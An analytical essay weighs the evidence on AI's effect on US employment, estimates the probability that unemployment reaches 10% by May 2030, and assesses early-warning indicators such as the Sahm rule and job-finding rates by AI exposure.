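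Benefit claims also miss the people most likely to be affected, since new graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than the classes of 2013 to 2020 did, and this shortfall also began before ChatGPT's release. They took a smaller share of well-paid jobs too, which suggests that graduates' difficulties extended beyond work AI can do. Graduates whose courses had covered more of the skills AI is good at found their first job slightly faster after the release, the opposite of what we would expect if AI had made those skills worthless.

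The Harvard economist David Deming also puts the start of the decline in junior hiring about six months before ChatGPT, and told public radio that remote work was the likelier cause (OPB, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026). Inexperienced employees are harder to train from a distance. The New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that adjusting for remote work narrows their 18% gap only to 15%, and that the gap also appears in jobs that require people to be on site, such as bank teller and receptionist. Other researchers, using LinkedIn-style profiles instead of payrolls, found that remote work explained much more. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis on the ADP data, the link with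 AI exposure remained, so the disagreement seems to come from the different data used.

According to Frank and colleagues, New York Fed researchers found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell at about the same rate. In the payroll study's ADP data, however, employment fell only among young workers. The two findings are compatible because young workers' employment depends far more on new hiring. Suppose 40% of a firm's young workers but only 10% of its older ones were hired in the past year. If the firm cuts hiring in both age groups by a quarter, its young workforce shrinks by 10% and its older one by 2.5%. Job losses concentrated among young workers are therefore not, on their own, a sign that AI is replacing junior staff.

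The timing evidence makes it unlikely that AI started the decline, but it explains less well why the decline has continued. Interest rates levelled off and then fell, yet the gap in the ADP data kept widening until at least June 2026, eight months after the claims data end. AI was also far more capable by then. Most plausibly, AI had little to do with the losses of 2022 and 2023 and has contributed more to those since, though no study has measured how much.

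### Longer searches for work

The employment studies count jobs, and someone who isn't hired for one job may find another. Studies of unemployment more directly measure what Amodei forecast, but their results conflict more.

The most recent update from the Budget Lab at Yale, dated 14 October 2026, found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI either. This is good evidence against a large effect on the whole workforce. The lab could easily miss a small effect, or one limited to a single age group, because the household survey it has used for its updates includes few people of any given age in any given occupation. A year earlier, a St. Louis Fed study reported by Fortune (2025)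 had seemed to find a connection, with the greatest overlap between AI adoption and rising unemployment in fields such as computing and mathematics. Frank and colleagues date the deterioration in those fields to early 2022.

New graduates should be the first to suffer if firms stop hiring juniors. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts their unemployment rate at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. The rise alone doesn't show that AI is to blame. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, points out in *Class of 2026* that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed jobs. This shows that something besides AI was hurting young workers, but AI could still have added to graduates' difficulties. Changes in who is looking for work can also distort the rate, as the Economic Innovation Group, another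 think tank, warns in *AI and Young-adult Jobs*.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the summer of 2026, which they considered perhaps the first in which firms used AI widely enough for an effect to show. Graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared those months with the same months in the four previous years. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly, either in absolute terms or relative to older graduates and to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. Comparing occupations, they found some sign that remote work was associated with higher unemployment.

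Counting the people who had stopped looking answers the objection that discouraged graduates drop out of the official rate. But "no significant rise" does not rule out a moderate one. If the survey reached 2,000 such graduates each summer and 7% of them were unemployed, a change of up to about 1.6 points from one summer to the next could be chance, and that is as large as SIEPR's whole three-year increase. The comparison summers also run from 2022 to 2025, so if AI had been hurting graduates gradually since 2023, the benchmark would already include some of the damage.

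In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026), the Cleveland Fed economist Barış Kaymak reported in November that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in those occupations are not losing their jobs any faster, but they take longer to find new ones. Some of the rise may be a return to normal, because the comparison starts in 2022, when unemployment in exposed occupations was unusually low. Frank and colleagues found that the risk of unemployment in these occupations has since returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level.

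Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), two Richmond Fed economists, found the same pattern with a different method. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* attributes the recent rise in US unemployment almost entirely to people taking longer to leave unemployment. They separate people who are nearly always in work from those who are unemployed more often. Before 2023, the first group left unemployment at similar speeds whether or not their occupations were exposed to AI. The main exception was the early 2000s, when personal computers were spreading. Since 2023, members of this group in exposed occupations have left unemployment more slowly than the rest.

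Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, attribute that divergence to AI. This goes further than their evidence supports, because their exposure scores date from 2020 and could also reflect the effects of interest rates or remote work. Their calculation of each group's contribution to the national slowdown in leaving unemployment since mid-2023 is more reliable. Workers in less exposed occupations account for about half of the slowdown, and AI is unlikely to explain why they are leaving unemployment more slowly.

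### Jobs that nobody advertised

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, tried to estimate how many white-collar jobs are missing (summarised in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment is 31.9 million, 1.5 million below the roughly 33.4 million it would have reached by now on its 2005–2019 path. It has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the shortfall to firms hiring fewer people, not to layoffs.

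The idea fits what Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Kaymak, and Borovičková and Macaluso found, but the 1.5 million figure is much less reliable. It depends on a trend from years when the US labour force was growing, and the labour force has shrunk over the past year. An economy with fewer available workers will fall short of its earlier trend with or without AI. The report also lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

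Their figures on job advertisements are more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed. The decline is modest, since a fall of 8% would reduce a share of 20%, for example, to 18.4%.

Evidence that AI has reduced employment in software is mixed. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) points out that developers' share of US employment rose over the past year, even though AI has changed their work more than most people's. He thinks AI probably contributes to young graduates' higher unemployment but can't explain all of it. He adds that AI could reduce hiring without automating anything, for instance by making employers unsure what staff they will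 need.

### How these results fit together

Many of the apparent contradictions come from counting different people.

| Study | What it measures | What it is likely to miss | Result for exposed workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Jobs at a fixed set of ADP's client firms | New firms and most small ones | Worse at ages 22–25 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Jobs at Danish workplaces | Anything after 2024 | Worse for the young, but not because of adopting firms |
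| Frank and colleagues | Unemployment insurance claims | New graduates with no work record | Worse, but from early 2022 |
| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 | Gradual harm in earlier summers | No significant change |
| Kaymak | Unemployment by occupation | Changes before late 2022 | Worse, because searches take longer |

Most of the results above are compatible with employers exposed to AI having cut their hiring of young people without laying anyone off. In that case, their existing staff would be unaffected, unemployed people in exposed occupations would take longer to find work, and claims for unemployment benefit would stay low. Many of the graduates they did not hire would find other work or study for longer, so graduate unemployment would rise less than the fall in hiring suggests.

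The ADP data and the national survey still disagree about the size of the change among young workers across the whole economy, and they can't both be right. Studies also disagree about the role of interest rates. In Frank and colleagues' model, rates account for most of the change in exposed occupations, although the researchers don't claim that any single force was decisive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same gap after adjusting for rates, but their adjustment may be too weak. It uses each occupation's sensitivity to rates before 2020, which mostly reflects manufacturing and construction, and the 2022 rate rises may have hurt software and consulting in ways it misses. However, rates can't easily explain the past year, when the gap kept growing even though rates were past their peak.

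Researchers could learn more about AI's effect on employment from data on which firms use AI, and for what, than from another exposure score. They can't get this information from the ADP records, because ADP removes the firms' names before sharing the data.

### What this means for the national rate

Even the most pessimistic of these results implies a small effect on national unemployment. In the ADP sample, people aged 22 to 25 hold less than 10% of all jobs, and in November 2022 about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Employment there has grown by 21 points less than in the other groups, so the missing jobs come to at most

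0.10 × 0.57 × 21% ≈ 1.2% of all jobs

If everyone who would have held those jobs were unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be about 1.2 percentage points higher. The true figure must be much lower. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was only a sixth as large in the national survey as in the ADP data, which would reduce the 1.2 points to 0.2. A graduate who works in a shop instead of an office also widens the gap twice, by shrinking one group and enlarging the other, without being unemployed. AI probably caused only part of the gap.

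The Richmond Fed results imply a similar figure. Unemployment rose by less than one percentage point between July 2023 and March 2026. Less exposed workers account for about half of the slowdown in job finding, so AI would have added less than half a point even if it explained all the rest. Goldman estimates that AI has been reducing employment by about 190,000 jobs a year, or roughly 0.1% of the labour force. An effect of a few tenths of a point is hard to distinguish from other influences on the unemployment rate, which has in any case fallen to 4.0%.

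These data already count against forecasts of rapid change. Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, said he was worried that the graduates of 2026 could face their highest unemployment in years "even without a recession". Fairlie and Wu, who quote him, found no such jump that summer. The early part of Amodei's range has also passed, and nobody has found AI pushing large numbers of existing workers out of their jobs, as he described. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went too far the other way when he called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". The widening gap among young workers doesn't prove him wrong, but it is good reason to take the possibility of AI reducing jobs seriously.

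Amodei's claim that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs has held up better than his unemployment figure, because the weakness in employment has appeared among young workers in exposed jobs. But the claim is still far from coming true. The employment shortfall for these workers in the ADP data grew from 15% to 19% in eleven months. At that pace it would be about 36% in May 2030, and to reach 50% by then it would have to grow almost twice as fast from now on. The shortfall also reflects all causes, not just AI, and the ADP sample probably overstates it.

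This evidence does little to confirm or refute forecasts for 2028 and later, because most of it describes the effects of weaker AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thinks firms have used AI as an excuse for job cuts, said that until December 2025 it "was not actually good enough" to do the jobs they were cutting. If he is right, the Danish records and the unemployment claims data end before AI became good enough, and the ADP data cover only the first six months afterwards.

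## What probability the record supports

A probability for Amodei's forecast has to come from the longer record, adjusted for what AI might change, because today's labour-market data can't show what will happen by 2030. This section estimates the probability that the official US unemployment rate reaches 10.0% or more in at least one month from December 2026 to May 2030. The rate was 4.0% in November, so it would have to rise by at least six percentage points within those 42 months.

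### Counting from the past

The simplest base rate is how often unemployment reached 10% within 42 months of being near today's level, taken here as 3.5 to 4.5%. The monthly figures since 1978 come from the Rhode Island Department of Labor and Training's *United States Labor Force Statistics* (2026), which reprints the national series. The count for earlier years is approximate because it relies on annual averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* (2024). Nine years from 1948 to 1977 averaged within the range, and no year in that period averaged above 8.5%. The count stops at May 2023, the last month with a full 42 months after it.

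| Period | Months at 3.5–4.5% | Followed by 10% within 42 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1977 | About 100 | 0 |
| 1998–2001 | 38 | 0 |
| 2006–2007 | 8 | 8 |
| 2017–March 2020 | 37 | 37 |
| October 2021–May 2023 | 19 | 0 |
| Total | About 200 | 45 |

The base rate is therefore about 22%, or 44% if the count starts in 1978. Neither figure is very reliable, because the windows overlap. The 42 months after April 2018 and the 42 months after May 2018 share all but one month, so they are hardly separate tests. Two hundred months contain fewer than five windows that don't overlap, and all 45 hits come from two episodes, the financial crisis and the pandemic.

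The pandemic accounts for 37 of the hits, but only because unemployment had been low for three years when it struck. If those 37 months had counted as misses, the base rate would be 4%. The financial crisis barely qualifies, because unemployment reached 10.0% in only one month, October 2009. Narrowing the starting range to 3.7–4.3% excludes the crisis.

Counting rises of six points avoids some of these problems. In the financial crisis, unemployment rose 5.6 points, from 4.4% to 10.0%, and the same rise from today's level would bring the rate to 9.6%. The rise in the early 1980s, from 5.6% to 10.8%, was smaller, at 5.2 points. Since 1948, only the pandemic has raised unemployment by six points or more within 42 months. The rate went from 3.5% to 14.8% in two months.

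The Great Depression is the other example. The official table *Civilian population and labor force, 1929–94* puts unemployment at 3.2% in 1929, and its figures for 1933 (12.8 million people out of a labour force of 51.6 million) give a rate of 25%. That makes two such rises in the 98 years from 1929 to 2026. If they arrive at random at that average pace, the chance of at least one in three and a half years is

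1 − e^(−2 × 3.5 / 98) ≈ 7%

Starting the count in 1929, on the eve of the Depression, raises the base rate. Starting in 1948 gives 4% with the pandemic alone and about 8% if the financial crisis counts as close enough. A reasonable base rate is therefore between 4% and 8%. An estimate of 22% gives the pandemic the weight of 37 events.

### Why a bell curve gives a much smaller number

Forecasters' past errors seem to offer another way to estimate the same probability. May 2030 is 14 quarters away, and the typical error (RMSE) at that distance was 2.01 percentage points for 1996–2015, according to Federal Reserve data. The SPF panel expects unemployment of about 4.3% in 2029, so 10% would be a miss of 5.7 points, or 2.8 times the typical error. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance of reaching 10% is about 0.2%. Allowing for a peak in any month, rather than in one particular quarter, might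 double it. If the typical error is instead 1.12 points, as it was for 1988–2007, the chance is less than one in five million.

The bell curve doesn't fit the forecast errors used to build it. The one-year-ahead forecast for 2009 was too low by almost four times the typical error for 1985 to 2015. Under a bell curve, an underestimate that large would occur about once in 25,000 years, but it occurred once in these 31. Leaving 2009 out of the typical error would make the miss look even less likely.

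Bell curves suit errors that add up from many small, unrelated causes. In a bad recession the causes reinforce each other, because job losses cut spending, which leads to more job losses. A more realistic method first estimates the chance of a recession and then how bad it would be. The United States has had 12 recessions since 1948, which implies roughly a 40% chance that one begins in any 42 months. One of the 12 raised unemployment by six points and another came close, so the chance of a rise that large is between 3 and 7% over the same period. This estimate uses the same episodes as the earlier count, so it doesn't independently confirm that count, but it shows that the bell curve gives too little weight to severe recessions.

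Karger and colleagues' survey of economists implies a lower probability than this. Extending the typical economist's range for the beginning of 2030 with a bell curve gives about a 1% chance of 10% unemployment, and a curve that leans towards high rates gives 2%. The gap is partly because those forecasts are for a single date, which could miss a short spike like the one in 2020, when unemployment was above 10% for only four months.

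### Adding AI to the calculation

Amodei's argument is that none of these episodes is a guide to what AI will do. A simple mixture can give that argument some weight without assuming it is right:

P = p × q₁ + (1 − p) × q₀

*P* is the probability of 10% unemployment. *p* is the probability of very rapid AI progress, as defined by the rapid scenario in Karger and colleagues' survey, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030. *q₁* is the probability of 10% unemployment if progress is that rapid, and *q₀* is the probability of 10% unemployment if it isn't.

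The three sets of inputs below are illustrations, not anyone's published forecast.

| | Sceptic | Middle | Alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, very rapid AI progress | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| *q₁*, 10% unemployment if progress is very rapid | 8% | 15% | 50% |
| *q₀*, 10% unemployment otherwise | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| *P*, 10% unemployment for any reason | 4.4% | 10.2% | 42% |

In the middle column, *q₀* comes from the historical count. *p* is far above the economists' 14% because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and agents have improved quickly since the survey. *q₁* is somewhat higher than the economists' and AI experts' estimates of a little over one in ten, because a peak in any month counts. It shouldn't be much higher on that evidence, because AI that reaches the rapid scenario in late 2030 would arrive after the deadline, and even AI that reaches it in 2028 would leave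 employers little time to reorganise.

Changing one input at a time, with the other two at their middle values, shows which matters most.

| Input changed | *P* at the sceptic's value | *P* at the alarmed value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 7.8% | 13.4% | 5.6 points |
| *q₁* | 7.4% | 24.2% | 16.8 points |
| *q₀* | 8.4% | 12.0% | 3.6 points |

Varying *q₁* across its range changes the answer three times as much as varying *p* does, partly because the range of *q₁* is so wide. It is wide because no past case shows what happens to employment once machines can do most work. The argument over whether AI resembles earlier technologies is entirely about the value of *q₁*.

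*q₁* also determines how much the speed of AI matters. A sceptic who puts *q₁* at 8% could accept the alarmed view that *p*, the chance of fast AI progress, is 80%, and still put the chance of 10% unemployment at only about 7%. For someone who puts *q₁* at 50%, cutting *p* from 80% to 10% lowers that chance from 42% to 14%. People who argue about benchmarks without first comparing their values of *q₁* may therefore be arguing about *p* when *q₁* matters more.

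The middle inputs are the easiest to defend, so the best single estimate of the probability is about 10%. The second table suggests a range of roughly 7 to 24%. Unemployment of 20%, the top of Amodei's range, is much less likely. The rate has not come near that level since the 1930s, even when the government shut down much of the economy, so a probability of 1 or 2% seems generous.

### For any reason, or because of AI

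All these figures cover 10% unemployment from any cause, including some that have little to do with AI. McBride reports that most analysts expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates again in December, to a range of 4.00 to 4.25%, and that markets expect another rise in January. Higher rates could cause a recession, as they did in the early 1980s.

To isolate AI, suppose it counts as the cause only if unemployment would otherwise have stayed below 10%. Suppose also that without very rapid progress AI makes no difference. The probability of 10% unemployment because of AI is then

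p × (q₁ − q₀)

Subtracting the cases in which a slump would have produced 10% unemployment anyway leaves a probability of 0.4% on the sceptic's inputs, 3.2% on the middle inputs and 32% on the alarmed inputs. On the middle inputs, if unemployment does reach 10%, the odds are about two to one that AI wasn't the cause.

A rise in unemployment may have more than one cause. If a recession alone would have taken unemployment to 8.5% and AI layoffs added another 1.5 points, both were necessary for it to reach 10%. AI could also raise unemployment without replacing any workers. The National Association for Business Economics polled 151 members in September for its *Economic Policy Survey* (2026), in which co-chair Selma Hepp said economists were paying more attention to the financial risks of funding AI infrastructure. If data-centre loans went bad and caused a banking crisis, AI would in an obvious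 sense have caused the resulting unemployment, but through a failed investment boom, which is almost the opposite of a machine doing everyone's work. Forecasters who name AI as the cause should state whether they count such a crash.

### What a year without a rise should change

The unemployment rate fell by half a percentage point in the year to November 2026. How much this should change the odds between two hypotheses depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

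Under a "fast" hypothesis, AI is already displacing people quickly enough to raise unemployment steadily to 10% by May 2030, or about 1.7 points a year. Under a "delayed" one, little happens until 2028, and then unemployment rises steeply. Under a third, AI has no noticeable effect on unemployment before the deadline. A flat or falling unemployment rate is unlikely under the fast hypothesis, say 20%, because something else would have to offset AI's effect. Its probability is higher, say 70%, under each of the other two, because both imply little effect from AI for now.

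| | Fast | Delayed | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of a flat year if true | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Belief after one flat year | 7% | 35% | 58% |
| Belief after two flat years | 2% | 37% | 61% |

The likelihood ratio between "fast" and "no effect" is 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, so one flat year cuts the odds on "fast" relative to "no effect" by more than two-thirds. The ratio between "delayed" and "no effect" is 1, so those odds stay at three to five however many flat years pass before 2028. "Delayed" also gains a little probability from "fast". It is therefore a mistake to treat a flat year as proof that AI won't cause unemployment, since that ignores the delayed hypothesis. It is also a mistake to keep moving the start date later, because the forecast can then never be proved wrong.

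The fixed deadline prevents that second move. If unemployment is still 4% at the end of 2027, it would have to rise six points in the remaining 29 months. The 5.6-point rise in the financial crisis also took 29 months, so the delayed hypothesis would then require a slightly worse shock than the one in 2008.

The past year may be weaker evidence than the table assumes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that labour force participation fell from 62.5% to 61.8%, and some displaced workers could be among those who left. Low immigration also means the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), said that the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough by most estimates. If these factors raise the chance of a flat year under the fast hypothesis from 20% to 40%, the probability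 of that hypothesis falls only to about 13%, not 7%.

But much of the drop in the labour force may be a change in counting. Rainey gave the drop as 1 million over the year, and in the monthly figures practically all of it happens between December 2025 and January 2026. January is when the Bureau normally brings in new population estimates without revising earlier months. From January to November the labour force hardly changed, about 540,000 more people were in work, and unemployment fell from 4.3% to 4.0%. That looks less like hidden displacement than the annual totals do, and it supports a probability nearer 7% than 13%.

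### What a confident forecaster risks

The Brier score shows how much it costs to be surer than the evidence allows. If the true chance of an event is *t* and a forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

t(1 − t) + (f − t)²

Nobody can avoid the first term, which comes from the event's own uncertainty. The second is the penalty for a wrong probability.

| Forecast of 10% unemployment | Score if it doesn't happen | Score if it does | Expected score if the true chance is 10% |
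|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.090 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.730 |

If the true chance of mass unemployment is 10%, a forecast of 90% adds 0.64 to the expected Brier score, where lower is better, while a forecast of 1% adds less than 0.01. The 1% forecast will probably score very well in June 2030, but it has a one-in-ten chance of scoring very badly. The Brier score on a single question is therefore a poor way to tell a careful 10% from a careless 1%, although the two imply very different things for anyone who has to plan. With the alarming inputs, which give a true chance of 42%, the 1% forecast would do much worse, with an expected score of 0.41 against 0.24 for a forecast of 42%.

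### Why a low probability doesn't settle whether to prepare

Some people will take a 10% chance, or a 3% chance that AI is responsible, as a reason to do nothing. That confuses how likely an event is with whether preparing for it is worth the money. Preparation pays if

P × L × r > C

where *L* is the harm the event would do, *r* is the share of it that the preparation would prevent, and *C* is what the preparation costs. A homeowner buys fire insurance on the same reasoning, with odds far lower than 10%.

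At 10% unemployment, about 10 million more Americans would be out of work than now. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm is $50,000 per person, or $500 billion in total, and that some measure would prevent a tenth of it. The measure would save $50 billion if unemployment reached 10%, so at a 10% chance of that happening, it is worth up to $5 billion today. If the measure helps only when AI is the cause, the relevant chance is 3.2% and the measure is worth $1.6 billion. Better unemployment insurance helps whatever causes the job losses, so the case for it is stronger than the case for an equally effective measure aimed only at AI.

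The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues reason in much the same way. They expected little rise in unemployment by 2030, yet 71.8% of them supported retraining for workers affected by AI. Far fewer supported a universal basic income (37.4%) or a job guarantee (13.7%), which cost much more. The survey paper also cites some evidence for retraining, a study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for workers displaced by imports. The study found that the programme shortened spells of unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average and raised total earnings by more than $18,000. It is uncertain whether retraining would work as well for people displaced by AI, since their new occupations might also be exposed to it.

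The same inequality also rules out some measures. A scheme that costs $20 billion and would prevent the same $50 billion of harm is worth it only if the chance of 10% unemployment is above 40%. The chance is barely above that on the pessimistic inputs and far below it on the others. A large possible harm doesn't justify every precaution against it or make it any more likely.

When people disagree that much about the probability, a government can pass the expensive scheme now and start paying for it only if unemployment crosses a set level, as Anthropic's policy framework suggests. This costs little if the sceptics are right. The trigger needs to trip early, because unemployment can rise faster than an agency can hire staff and open training places. In the financial crisis, unemployment rose from 5.0% to 9.5% in fourteen months.

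## Which early signals would show that rapid job loss has begun

A scheme that starts paying out when unemployment crosses a set level needs warning before that happens. A useful warning sign moves before the national unemployment rate does, rarely gives false alarms, and separates the effects of AI from those of interest rates, immigration and ordinary recessions. No available statistic meets all three criteria, because the fastest ones don't show the cause and those that do are slow or noisy.

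In a downturn, quits usually fall first, layoffs rise soon after, and then unemployment goes up, according to Amanda Michaud of the Minneapolis Fed, interviewed in *In pursuit of maximum employment* (McKay, 2026). People stop quitting when they doubt they can find a better job. But quits are a poor early signal at the moment, because they are already low and unemployment has fallen anyway. The job sites Indeed and Glassdoor, in a report cited by Carbonaro, estimate that quits are about 349,000 a month below what workers' dissatisfaction would predict.

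### The Sahm rule and the recession that didn't come

The best-known early signal of a recession is the Sahm rule, which comes from Sahm (2019), in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*. The economist Claudia Sahm wanted the US government to send households money automatically at the start of a recession, so she needed a trigger that anyone could calculate from published data:

S = latest three-month average of the unemployment rate − lowest such average in the previous 12 months

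The rule signals a recession when *S* reaches 0.5 percentage points. Averaging over three months removes some of the random variation, and comparing with a recent low allows for changes in the normal level of unemployment. The rule is based on a historical pattern, not a theory. Once US unemployment has risen by half a point, it has nearly always kept rising.

The Sahm rule's record was very good until 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024), it had signaled each of the nine recessions since 1960 by the fourth month, with one clear false alarm, in November 1976. It signaled a recession in April 2008, eighteen months before unemployment peaked at 10.0%.

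In July 2024, unemployment reached 4.3% and *S* reached 0.53, but no recession followed. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo told Fortune (2024) that the rule was "designed for a decline in labor demand, not a rise in immigration", and Sahm agreed. New arrivals count as unemployed while they look for work, so the rate can rise even if nobody loses a job. Immigration was probably only part of the reason, because the Congressional Research Service attributed almost two-thirds of that year's rise in unemployment to people who had lost jobs. Layoffs had not increased, so they must have been taking longer to find work.

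The rule could also miss job losses caused by AI, because unemployment might never rise by half a point if many displaced workers stopped looking for jobs. In 2019, Sahm considered whether people entering or leaving the labour market might distort the signal, but found it reliable at the start of past recessions. The rule also does not show how far unemployment will rise. Unemployment rose by similar amounts before the recessions of 2001 and 2008, but the rise that followed was more than twice as large in 2008.

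Michaillat and Saez (2024) try to improve the rule by adding job vacancies. Their indicator in *Has the Recession Started?* is the smaller of the rise in unemployment and the fall in vacancies. This lets them lower the threshold to 0.3 points without producing more false alarms in historical data. An influx of job-seekers shouldn't trigger this version if employers are still advertising as many jobs as before.

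In a larger search for a better rule, *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2025, updated October 2026) combined unemployment and vacancies in 95,832 ways and found 1,028 that would have caught every recession since 1929 with no false alarms. Michaillat then compared methods for choosing among these rules by applying each method to earlier data and testing its choices on later recessions. Choosing the rules that had given the earliest first warnings worked worst. When he simulated the whole procedure from 1978 onwards, it also mistook the slowdown of 2023–2024 for a recession.

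Michaillat had 15 recessions to learn from, but AI has never caused mass unemployment. Researchers can measure how often a proposed signal would have given a false alarm, but not whether it would detect mass unemployment caused by AI. The thresholds for AI therefore have to be based mainly on the size of the random error in each statistic.

The Sahm indicator is now about zero, and a three-month average unemployment rate of about 4.6% would trigger it. If unemployment climbed steadily from 4% to 10% by May 2030, the indicator would trigger after about half a year, with the rate a little under 5%. Near misses deserve some attention too. Employ America's *Even if Sahm rules might not be right this time* criticises treating readings below 0.5 as safe and readings above it as dangerous. Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* shows that the indicator reached 0.43 in November 2025 before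 falling back.

### How noisy the official figures are

The unemployment rate has to change by at least 0.21 percentage points in a month before statisticians can be 90% confident that the change isn't chance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives this threshold in *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate*, and reports that only two monthly changes between January 2024 and March 2026 met it. A rise or fall of a tenth of a point is therefore too small to reliably distinguish from sampling error.

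The error is growing because fewer people answer the surveys. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found that between 2015 and 2025 the response rate fell from 87% to 69% for the household survey, which produces the unemployment rate, and from 62% to 42% for the employer survey, which produces the monthly count of jobs. In April 2025 the Bureau relaxed its precision requirement, so the household survey now has to detect monthly changes in the unemployment rate of 0.3 points instead of 0.2. A low response rate does more damage if the people who don't answer differ from those who do. Studies have found little sign of this bias in the unemployment rate, but GAO found no studies that cover the years since 2021.

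The Bureau also revises its job count after publication, as late replies and tax records come in. It first reported that employers had added 187,000 jobs in July 2023, then changed the figure to 157,000, 236,000, 184,000 and finally 148,000. Larger corrections come once a year. According to *Update* (Sahm, 2026), one of them removed 898,000 jobs from the count for March 2025, and the total reduction exceeded a million by the end of that year. Job growth had stalled in 2025 without a recession, and the first figures had not shown it.

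The Bureau of Labor Statistics has to use a model to estimate employment at newly opened and recently closed firms. The model relies on past patterns, so its errors are largest when the economy changes suddenly. If new firms used AI to operate with fewer staff, the Bureau could overcount their jobs for a year or more.

Researchers measure job-finding by interviewing the same people in consecutive months, so the shutdown that left October 2025 without an unemployment rate also removed two months of job-finding data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then had to weight the November responses differently from usual, and the Sahm indicator came close to its threshold that month.

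### Comparing the candidates

The table sets out the main candidates. The sampling errors are at 90% confidence unless the text says otherwise.

| Signal | Source and timing | Error | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-finding and separation rates by AI exposure | Household survey, monthly; researchers need some weeks to split it by occupation | At least 3 points for job-finding and 0.14 for separations, year on year | Interest rates or remote work affecting the same jobs |
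| Unemployment of recent graduates | Household survey, monthly | About 1.6 points between two summers (95% confidence) | A general hiring slump |
| Hiring and vacancies | Employer survey, monthly, about five weeks late; private data on job advertisements are faster | Large for single industries; the official survey has no occupations | The end of a hiring boom |
| New claims for unemployment benefit | State records, weekly, within days | No sampling error | An ordinary recession, or a storm |
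| Employers' stated reasons for layoffs | Private count, monthly, within days | Unknown, because it isn't a sample | Firms blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway |
| State layoff notices | State records, usually 60 days before the layoffs | No sampling error, but small layoffs are exempt | Ordinary closures |
| Wages in exposed jobs | Payroll firms, monthly; official figures by occupation, yearly | Small in large payroll data | A change in who holds the jobs |
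| Output rising while employment falls within firms | Company accounts and official industry data, quarterly | Revisions of up to 0.5% in total employment, more for single industries | Outsourcing |
| Participation | Household survey, monthly | 0.36 points over a year | Ageing, or new population estimates |

Job-finding and separation rates by exposure come closest to measuring what Amodei forecast, but they rest on few people. If 69% of the 60,000 households in the survey respond and each has two adults, the survey reaches some 83,000 adults, of whom about 2,100 are unemployed. The Census Bureau interviews roughly three-quarters of them again the following month. Dividing those between more and less exposed occupations leaves about 800 in each group. The margin of error for a change in the gap between the groups, comparing one quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, is about

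1.645 × √[p(1 − p) / n] × √2 × √2 / √3

where *p* is the rate and *n* the number of people in each group. One √2 is there because the calculation compares two groups and the other because it compares two years, while averaging three months divides the error by √3. This gives 3 points for a job-finding rate of 26%. For separations, with about 18,000 employed people in each group, it gives 0.14 points. The true errors are larger because the survey's design is more complicated than a simple random sample.

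Even so, this is precise enough to be useful. If the monthly separation rate of the more exposed half of workers rose by 0.2 percentage points, about 164,000 more people would lose their jobs each month. That is almost exactly the pace at which AI would displace 10 million people in five years.

Claims for unemployment benefit could reveal the same pace sooner. If everyone displaced made a claim, they would add about 38,000 a week to the recent average of 195,000, an increase of a fifth. But that average is very low by past standards, so a return to more normal levels would produce a similar rise. Claims also miss most new graduates, and the studies so far suggest that AI affects hiring first.

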